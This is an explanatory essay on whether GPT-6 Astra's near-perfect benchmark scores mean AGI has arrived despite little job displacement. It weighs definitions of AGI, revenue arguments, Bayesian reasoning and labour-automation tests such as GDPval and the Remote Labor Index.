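# Does strong benchmark performance imply AGI if AI has not displaced workers broadly?

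## Test scores, AGI and displacement: what the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads X-rays. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and about 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, two tests built to be very hard for AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought AGI was here. Yet the US jobs report for November showed unemployment at 4.0 percent, near its lowest in almost two years. One might expect it to be much higher if machines can now do what people do.

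Brockman's words were less definite than some of the headlines. According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there", while Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him more mildly as saying it is "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era has begun. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but that it hadn't happened that way. The Australian magazine Information Age reported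 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here.

### What the two tests ask

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models with each other or with humans. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

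ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, hired game developers to make them and keeps 110 of them private so that nobody can train a model on the answers. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, which differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, Astra scored 99.9 percent and needed fewer actions than the median human player on most levels. With the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down, it scored 62.7 percent, up from 7.8 percent for OpenAI's previous best model. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to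 solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra has not done.

The foundation had said in advance that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove a model was AGI. The game developer Lukas Donkers explained in Push to Talk's interview *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, when the best models scored under 1 percent, that the test could only show that AGI did not exist, which it would do for as long as it remained unsolved. Any AGI should pass, since ordinary people do, but something short of AGI might pass too. ARC Prize kept to this position after Astra's result and declined to call the model AGI because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the open-ended real world.

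Donkers also personally doubted that the large AI companies would solve the benchmark with more money and computing power. He thought it would take a completely new kind of system, because current ones mostly recombine what they have memorised. Within months, a large company's model had almost solved it. We can't tell from the score whether such models learn on the fly better than he believed or the games required less of that ability than he believed.

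FrontierMath Tier 4, by contrast, consists of 43 research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, estimates in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days. The model submits its answer as a short piece of code, and a program checks it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's exact score as 97.6 percent, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems, since two of the 43 are public. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. But the ability behind the score is real, since Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

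It is unclear how far such ability extends beyond mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announces a companion set of unsolved problems, contrasts research questions with "problems contrived for a test" and acknowledges that mathematics may turn out to be unusually easy for AI because it is so formal, as chess and Go were. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham writes that most reasoning tests use text-only tasks that take an expert a few hours at most and have answers that are easy to grade. He considers this approach obsolete because models now saturate such tests, and adds that tasks with real-world relevance seldom have short right-or-wrong answers.

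Astra's other results are similarly uneven. In the September figures in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, it ranks first on mathematics benchmarks but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. In OpenAI's launch tables, it scores 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which the company lists under professional work, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. A score of 99.9 percent on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance on another, though neither of these lower scores measures the share of a job that Astra can do.

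### Displacement and exposure

Displacement is a fall in demand for human labour in some kind of work because machines now do it. Layoffs are the form people notice, but employers also displace labour when they stop hiring or offer less pay because a machine could do part of the work. If only translators lose commissions, the displacement is limited to one trade. The dispute over AGI is about broad displacement, which would affect many occupations at once and be large enough to change employment in the whole economy.

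An occupation's exposure, which is easy to confuse with displacement, is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a model could help with seven of a bookkeeper's ten weekly tasks, the exposure is 70 percent, whether the bookkeeper's firm uses the model every day or not at all. That figure doesn't show whether the firm will want fewer bookkeepers.

### Two families of definition

Most definitions of AGI belong to one of two families. Under a cognitive definition, a system is AGI if it has the breadth and level of a person's mental abilities, whether or not anyone employs it. Fortune (2025) reports the AI researcher Peter Voss's account of an early version, in which the machine should be able to learn any mental task within the reach of a "competent human" and then do it reliably. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human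 can. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a proposal by 33 authors, drawing on intelligence testing, that an AGI should match a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability. When they tested the models of the day, they found a "jagged" profile, strong in knowledge and very weak in long-term memory. The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another, but none of them mentions jobs.

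An economic definition of AGI is based on the work a system can do. The best-known example is in OpenAI's Charter, the company's public statement of principles, which describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a launch-day article, Forlini recalled the definition as covering *all* economically valuable work, a far higher bar than *most*. Some versions also require the machine to be cheaper than the worker, but the Charter does not. OpenAI also has a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is closer to the cognitive definitions. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans this definition refers to and what the systems must be smarter at.

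### What the economic definition leaves open

Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration in Mexico, examined whether the rival definitions could settle a public dispute about whether AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones grades each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether people can turn it into a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it specifies how independently the system must act, whether it specifies whom to compare the system with, and whether it keeps its meaning over time. The Charter's wording gets "partial" on all five.

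The Charter does not specify which occupations count, or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. It sets no standard of quality, so the machine might have to beat an average practitioner or a very good one. It also does not specify how much supervision an "autonomous" system may have, though a model that needs a lawyer to read its every contract is different from one that works alone. It mentions neither cost nor time. Leaving out time may be the most awkward omission, because the set of valuable tasks changes. Once a machine does a task for pennies, people stop paying much for it, and the task begins to drop out of the category that defines the threshold. Johnson made the related objection that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

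Surveys of AI experts suggest how much such details of definition matter. In the figures that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for unaided machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the full automation of *labour* reached even odds only in 2116. The surveys predate the current models, so the dates are now of little use. The 69-year gap is still instructive, because the two questions sound almost the same to a casual reader.

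The paper's deeper criticism is that economic value is not a cognitive property. A machine can displace workers by operating cheaply and at scale, without matching human thought. A supermarket self-checkout, for example, does a cashier's work without understanding anything. A system might also match people in some kind of thinking that nobody pays for. Aguilera Briones grants that the economic definition is attractive mainly because it measures the consequence most people care about. But the definition mixes a claim about ability with a claim about markets, and anyone who uses it to measure intelligence needs to justify that use.

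To compare the definitions, Aguilera Briones applied each one to the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim could pass under a definition based only on performance on chosen tasks, but it failed under the definitions based on intelligence testing and learning efficiency. The economic definition produced no verdict, for lack of evidence that AI was substituting for labour. One author made all these judgements, and some of the evidence is already out of date. The learning-efficiency verdict rested on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24 percent of the private tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI now lists Astra at 95 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The newer score does not change the economic result, since puzzle scores are not evidence about labour.

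### From a score to the statistics

Whether strong scores can imply AGI while workers keep their jobs therefore depends on the definition of AGI. The economic definition refers to work directly, so if a system could outperform people at most paid work and employers kept hiring people as before, that would need explaining. But the Charter's wording concerns what systems can do, and a system could meet it without anyone having lost a job. The cognitive definition is even less closely tied to employment. A gifted person who never takes a job is still gifted, and steady human employment is evidence against a machine's intelligence only under further assumptions about what firms would do with it.

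Those assumptions form a chain, and each step can fail even when all the earlier ones hold:

1. A model scores highly on a benchmark.
2. It produces work that a client or employer would accept.
3. It can do whole jobs, including the tasks that hold up all the others.
4. It does them for less than a worker costs, with checking and failures included.
5. Firms adopt it.
6. Employers as a whole then want less human labour.
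7. The fall is large enough, and of the right kind, to appear in official statistics.

The economic definition places AGI at step 3, or at step 4 if it includes "more cheaply", while a cognitive definition places it near the start. The choice of definition affects how strongly the absence of broad displacement counts as evidence against AGI. Suppose that each step follows from the one before with an illustrative probability of 80 percent, and that broad displacement would not happen without AGI. From step 1 there are six steps to go, and the probability of completing all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. Broad displacement would then be absent about three times in four even if a cognitive AGI existed, so its absence should lower the odds that one exists by only about a quarter. From step 3 there are four steps to go, and the odds fall by 41 percent; from step 4 they fall by about half. If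 the probability for each step were 95 percent, the absence of displacement would lower the odds of even a cognitive AGI by almost three quarters.

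## The argument that AGI would already have replaced workers

People who doubt that AGI has arrived often reason backwards from the labour market. Written out as premises, their argument is:

1. An AGI could do most knowledge work, meaning paid work that consists mainly of reading, writing and thinking.
2. Firms would quickly buy labour of that kind.
3. Purchases on that scale would cause broad displacement, or at least bring AI companies enormous revenue.
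4. Neither has happened.
5. So today's systems are not AGI.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its four premises must accept the conclusion. Part of its appeal is that it doesn't rely on benchmarks, since a company can't raise its revenue by training a model on the test questions. But only the fourth premise is an observation. The second and third are predictions about what firms would do. The first is nearly true by definition if AGI is defined economically, but it is a substantial claim if AGI is defined cognitively.

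### Easier than hiring

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) defends the second premise by comparing AI with a new employee. He defines AGI as a system that could completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Some people say AI has seen limited use outside coding because new technology always spreads slowly, an explanation Patel calls "cope". He argues that a real AGI could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and absorb what its other copies had already learned there. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but another copy of a proven model carries no such risk. Since firms hire people all the time despite these difficulties, Patel expects them to take on AI labour far more easily. He had made the same point more briefly in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Timelines June 2025* (2025), arguing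 that large companies were holding back because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, and that stodgy management had little to do with it. He thinks the models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job.

Patel also borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants join an economy at once, without anyone having to rebuild it around them first. Byrnes argues that an AGI could do whatever they do to fit in. A person can find out what a firm needs and adjust to it, unlike a steam engine, which can't redesign the factory it stands in.

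In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) defines AGI as a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running companies, carrying out research and learning new skills. He added that it did not yet exist. The comparison with immigrants suits such a system, but one that meets only a cognitive definition might be much less enterprising. Immigrants also have some advantages that have little to do with intelligence, such as a legal identity and the ability to sign a contract or answer for a mistake in court. An AI as capable as an immigrant doctor would still need someone to license it.

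The comparison is also a problem for the third premise, because skilled immigrants do not seem to displace anyone. The management professor Britta Glennon reviewed the research and found that they do not take jobs from American-born skilled workers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. She also found that firms facing immigration limits tend to move work abroad, automate it or change what they do instead of hiring locally. Noahpinion's *Roundup 86 unintended consequences* reports a study by Kwon, Lee and Monras of a 2016 rule that let foreign science and engineering graduates work in the United States for longer. The areas that gained more of these graduates also gained new firms and more demand for skilled native workers.

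Byrnes expects something similar of AGI. In the discussion under his essay, he compares AGIs to a growing population, which buys more of everything as well as producing more. A commenter doubted this because humans consume things for their own sake, while an AI's spending would have to serve its owners' finances. Immigrants also want wages and arrive in limited numbers, whereas a company could run millions of copies of a model for less than any human would accept. So the immigration research shows only that rapid uptake need not bring displacement, not that AGI would leave existing jobs intact. If so, the argument has to rely more on the revenue half of the third premise, since somebody would be paying for the AI labour whatever happened to existing workers.

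### The revenue test

Patel estimates that knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. He argues that if AI were AGI, firms would spend trillions a year on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. He wrote that the labs' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", a factor of 10,000, because the models were nowhere near as capable as knowledge workers.

The gap was large, but smaller than that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at about $30 billion at the end of 2025. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, the gap was a factor of 1,000. Even at $100 trillion, the top of Patel's range, it would have been about 3,300.

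The gap has since narrowed. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to its filing with the US securities regulator (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion through November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026), which brings the latest total to about $131 billion.

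| Date | Combined run rate | Gap to $30 trillion in wages |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $30 billion | 1,000 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 290 times |
| October–November 2026 | $131 billion | 230 times |

Patel predicted that by 2030 models would start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. The revenue he expected by 2030 has therefore largely arrived four years early.

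Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, when earlier reports had implied about $70 billion. It was still $50 billion at the end of November, despite the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, and the company's quarterly performance was almost 20 percent below its own projections. A sceptic can fairly point out that customers did not rush to buy the model that OpenAI's president said marked the arrival of AGI.

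Others draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same companies' growth. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists Anthropic's revenue, then growing at an annualised 8,400 percent, among the evidence that AI is accelerating. Growth later slowed to about 140 percent a year, based on the rise in Anthropic's run rate from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion three months later. Anthropic warns in its own filing that growth may slow (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

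Revenue growth is also hard to interpret because, as You and Bye point out, it can come from better models or from more customers adopting existing ones. They suggest that much of the surge in 2026 may be due to coding agents, programs that let a model write, run and correct software by itself, which became good enough for wide use around the end of 2025. One of Patel's readers had made a related objection on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, writing that without the engineering behind such tools, Patel would have mistakenly argued that the best models were useless for coding. Models might likewise seem useless for other kinds of work only because nobody has built the tools yet. Patel could answer that a new employee doesn't wait for somebody to build a tool, and that an AGI could build its own.

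A more basic problem is that revenue depends on price. Suppose a model can do a $100,000 job with $2,000 worth of computing, and several companies sell equally good models. Competition will then push the price towards $2,000, and AI could replace $1 trillion worth of work while bringing in only $20 billion. Patel himself expects competition between the labs to stay fierce. Firms might buy far more labour at such prices, which would restore some of the revenue, but there is no reason to expect the total to match the wages AI replaced.

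Patel has since shortened his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that this was most of a decade away or more. He cites AI's progress in mathematics, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, rather than revenue. In December 2025 he had found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could work out how to build AGI while lacking a child's ability to learn. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days after the first essay, Patel (2026) still says that AIs are worse than humans at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he says, but it can't be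 his video editor. So even Patel, who has a low opinion of what current models can do at work, does not take modest revenue today as a sign that AGI is far off.

### Moving the goalposts

Patel concedes that critics are often right to accuse AI sceptics of raising the standard for AGI each time a machine meets it, but he defends some of these changes. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he writes, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Researchers have since solved the problems that seemed to prevent this, such as general understanding and reasoning, but the automation has not followed. He thinks it reasonable to conclude that intelligence and labour involve more than he had realised, and he expects to reach the same conclusion again in 2030.

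This is sound for the tests. Passing them was supposed to indicate that a machine could do people's jobs, and if they are poor indicators, one should look for better ones. A doctor who stops trusting an unreliable blood test hasn't changed the definition of the disease. Similarly, Patel's own standard, 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, can stay the same when the tests change.

However, he goes further and writes that the absence of trillions in revenue shows his earlier *definition* of AGI was too narrow. If AGI is by definition whatever earns trillions, then a system without that revenue is not AGI, whatever the facts about firms or labour markets. But then we can't infer anything about the system's cognitive abilities from the conclusion that it isn't AGI.

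### The case from cognitive evidence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, Chen, Belkin and two other academics (2026) argue that AGI is already here. Their case does not rely on economic evidence. They use an informal idea of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and argue that no single test can establish general intelligence in machines or people. They say we credit other people with it because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and that the evidence builds up gradually.

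Chen and colleagues group their evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson sets out in an article for the University of California. The first tier, basic literacy and adequate conversation, is roughly what the Turing test requires. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the humans. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few humans ever achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and they saw no reason to demand the third of machines, since we don't demand it of each other.

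They also say that general intelligence need not be perfect, cover every possible task, work like a human brain or exceed human ability. They reject profitability as a criterion too, because speed, efficiency and profit are possible results of intelligence, not part of it.

Their answer to a different objection weakens the first premise more. Critics had objected that language models don't set their own goals or act unprompted. Chen and colleagues agree but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Very few employers could run an office where every worker had to be prompted to act. Such a system might be generally intelligent and still unable to hold most jobs, in which case full employment is no evidence against its intelligence.

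This answer is hard to reconcile with the definition Chen and colleagues began with. Keeping a project on schedule and noticing that a client's request makes no sense are cognitive tasks that humans do, and a system that could do almost all such tasks ought to be employable. Commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story noticed a similar shift. He observes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but dismiss critics' demand for tasks that require a body as a bias in favour of humans.

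In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. He argues that a vast table with a stored reply to every possible message would pass any typed test without being intelligent. We infer intelligence in other people partly because we know they have ordinary brains, and we have no such knowledge about a machine built to imitate them. If he is right, though, the labour market is no better a test than an olympiad, because employers also judge by output, and a good enough table would put people out of work.

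### A reply that rejects both tests

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus respond directly to Chen and colleagues. They say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that later writers weakened the term by equating it with either benchmark performance or the ability to do a large share of economically useful work. They reject both definitions.

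Proponents of this argument illustrate the weakness of judging by output with a study that asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdict as the people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer anyway. An employer would care about this difference even if most of the verdicts agreed, because somebody has to check the work of an assistant that sounds confident even when the evidence is weak.

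They reject the economic definition but still use economic evidence against AGI. They cite studies finding that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations, an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms saw meaningful returns. These positions are consistent, because low returns could be evidence that a system lacks flexibility or reliability, just as a fever is evidence of an infection without being part of its definition. But this inference assumes that flexible, reliable systems would soon produce high returns, which is the second premise of the displacement argument.

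The evidence is also weaker than it looks. The task studies date from 2023, so they cover much older models, and Acemoglu's figure is a projection, not a measurement. The treatment of mathematics is out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI's early solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, partly because some had stayed open through obscurity, which can't be said of a Millennium Prize problem. They might still cite the philosopher Toby Ord's point, which Patel quotes in his November essay, that AI is starting to automate proof but there is little sign that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields.

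### Displacement without general intelligence

Even if the absence of displacement counts against AGI, its presence is not equally strong evidence for AGI. The pseudonymous engineer ParrotRobot (2025) points out in *ParrotRobot's Shortform* that more than half the people of England once worked in agriculture. Far fewer do now, and much of the work is done by machines, such as combine harvesters, that are not generally intelligent.

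ParrotRobot uses the example to show a flaw in the Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work". Farm machines outperform humans at most of the work that existed before them, but they produce far less than half of today's economic value. ParrotRobot therefore prefers to ask what share of valuable work AI could do *after* the economy has adjusted. Another user, robo, objects that someone in 1800 who asked how much of the 2025 economy consisted of mechanised farming would get a tiny number, about the same as for top hats, and would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. ParrotRobot replies that under robo's measure, which counts only the tasks that existed at the starting date, fifty years of ordinary software could gradually automate half of those tasks and count as AGI without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

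A wave of layoffs would therefore not prove that AGI exists, since many narrow programs could together cause one. But if accountants, nurses and site managers all lost work within two or three years, narrow tools would be a less plausible explanation for such fast and broad losses than they are for the loss of farm jobs, which took generations.

### How far the evidence should move belief

The numbered argument treats its premises as certain, which few people believe them to be. It is more useful to ask how likely today's employment figures would be if AGI existed, and how likely if it did not. Bayes' rule gives the effect on belief:

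odds of AGI afterwards = odds before × (chance of no broad displacement if AGI exists ÷ chance of no broad displacement if it does not)

As an illustration, suppose someone starts with a 50 percent belief that AGI exists and puts the chance of seeing no broad displacement without AGI at 0.95, leaving 0.05 for displacement by narrow machines like those on farms. If any AGI would be cheap and would have been on sale for years, the chance of seeing no broad displacement with AGI might be only 0.1. Seeing none would then lower the person's belief that AGI exists to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.95), or about 10 percent. If the AGI would instead be expensive and only a few months old, that chance might be 0.7, and belief would fall only to about 42 percent.

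| Chance that AGI would leave employment intact | Belief in AGI, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 percent |
| 0.3 | 24 percent |
| 0.5 | 34 percent |
| 0.7 | 42 percent |

The result also depends on initial confidence. Someone who was 80 percent confident because of the benchmark scores would drop to 30 percent in the cheap case but only to 75 percent in the expensive one. Revenue can't be treated as independent evidence, because slow adoption by firms would hold down both revenue and displacement. Multiplying the two ratios would count that slow adoption twice.

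Most of the disagreement is about the number in the left-hand column. Patel and Byrnes would put it low, because they think a real AGI would fit into a firm more easily than a new employee does. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan would presumably put it much higher, since he argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. For Astra in particular, the number can hardly be low, because only about two months separate its release from the November jobs report. For AGI in general, it depends on the later steps of the chain, from cost to employers' demand for labour. The number should also fall over time. If systems like Astra stay on sale for years at falling prices and employment still holds up, the argument against calling them AGI will be much stronger than it is now.

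## From test scores to work a client would accept

How well a high benchmark score predicts work that somebody would pay for depends heavily on the benchmark. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a win rate of 70.9 percent against industry professionals on GDPval, a test with tasks from 44 occupations. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects, the same model produced work that a client would accept in at most 2.5 percent of cases. In both tests, people compared the model's work with a professional's.

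### Why scores run ahead of usefulness

Most benchmarks exist to tell AI models apart. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and often include only tasks that are easy to grade. A program can't easily check whether a chart makes its point or a contract protects the client, so benchmarks tend to leave out such work, even though people do it for a living.

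Scores also depend heavily on how hard the testers make the test, and a high score at an easy setting can hide a low one at a harder setting. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17 percent at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85 percent.

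AI companies sometimes train a model for a particular benchmark, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a high school student to the SAT. This raises the score more than the ability it is meant to measure. Testers can partly guard against this by using material that the model has had little exposure to. The models have a lot of information about Slay the Spire, which is almost ten years old, so Epoch AI repeated the experiment with a sequel released in 2026. Astra won 35 percent of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, so the two figures aren't comparable, but the result suggests that the model was not just relying on information about the old game.

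Benchmark tasks also tend to come with complete instructions. Even in the Remote Labor Index, every project has a written brief and all the files needed to finish it, and the index excludes projects that require direct contact with the client. In ordinary work, the request is often vague. Someone has to ask what the client means, find the right spreadsheet, and perhaps discover halfway through that the client wanted something else. A model could be excellent at carrying out a clear brief and still be poor at turning a vague request into one.

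Published scores can also reflect better conditions than a customer would have. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra give each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, but a customer has to pick a level before seeing the result.

Partial credit may be the most misleading practice of all. The same tables put Astra at 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, but they label this a partial score. To see why that matters, suppose that a piece of work has ten requirements and that a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

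| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65 percent | 1 percent |
| 80 percent | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 35 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent |
| 98 percent | 82 percent |

Real requirements are not independent, and some matter more than others. But if a client needs all ten, a model that earns 65 percent in partial credit is almost useless without someone to repair its work. The table also shows that the share of usable work can rise suddenly. It more than doubles when partial credit rises only from 90 to 98 percent.

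### GDPval: would an expert prefer the AI's work?

OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from nine sectors that contribute heavily to US GDP. The occupations include compliance officers, social workers, film editors, shipping clerks and real estate brokers. Experts compare the AI's finished work with a professional's and say which they prefer. In updated results, several models scored above 50 percent, which marks parity with the professionals, and the best reached roughly 74 percent.

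That 74 percent includes ties as well as wins, so the parity line is a little too low. If expert graders called a fifth of the comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, each side would score 60 percent. But the professionals won only about 26 percent of the comparisons outright, so they could have been ahead overall only if nearly half were ties. The best models had probably caught up with the professionals on these tasks.

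An expert who prefers one of two reports may still think neither is good enough to send to a client. The win rate from such comparisons also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. An employer might not care if the AI lost because its slides were slightly ugly, but would probably care if it lost because of a wrong figure in a compliance report. Two models with identical win rates could therefore need very different amounts of supervision.

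The launch tables for GPT-6 Astra have no GDPval score, but OpenAI lists results on two sets of its internal tasks. Astra scored 50.0 percent on the design tasks and 40.9 percent on the data science tasks, the best result listed for each.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results, and Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains the design. The designers collected 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. These include 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The median project took the original freelancer 11.5 hours, but a few very long ones raised the mean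 to 28.9 hours. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and has to deliver the finished product. For each project, three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as fulfilling the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

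Scale AI reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. But at launch almost everything failed, and evaluators can easily agree about obvious failures. Two people who each passed a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree about 95 percent of the time. The figure therefore doesn't show whether evaluators agree on borderline work, which will matter more as the models improve.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent:

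| Model | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (at launch) | 2.5 percent | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 percent | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 percent | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 percent | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 percent | 38 |

The right-hand column is calculated from the published percentages, each of which matches a whole number of projects out of 240. Scale AI keeps 230 of the projects private and makes the other ten public. Some earlier reports gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1 percent, which would match 37 of the 230 private projects, so the discrepancy may come from whether the public projects are included.

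The index has no published margin of error. If we treat the projects as a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 20 percent. Chance could easily explain the gap of five projects between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but not the rise from six projects to 38.

But some of the improvement since launch must be due to changes in the agents' set-up, not just better models. At launch, the agents worked with simpler software and a lower spending limit. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a higher spending limit. It also added a second AI agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own work. These changes can't explain why Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8,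 which had nearly the same set-up, though Fable 5 had a higher spending limit because it costs more to run.

#### What the failures look like

At launch, Scale AI found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the failed projects, including drawings that looked like a child's. In 35.7 percent, something was missing, such as the end of a video. Technical faults, such as corrupt or empty files, affected 17.6 percent, and 14.8 percent had parts that did not match, such as a house that changed shape from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

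The newer failures are less crude. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, looked carelessly rounded. Another client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a new plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was bare and misshapen.

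The bathroom example also shows a problem with grading. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, and adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the humans' 3.3 percent. On two new models, the judge gave automation rates of 17.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 18.8 percent for Opus 4.8, while human evaluators had given 6.3 and 8.3 percent. The judge's rates for the new models were two to three times too high, but it still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

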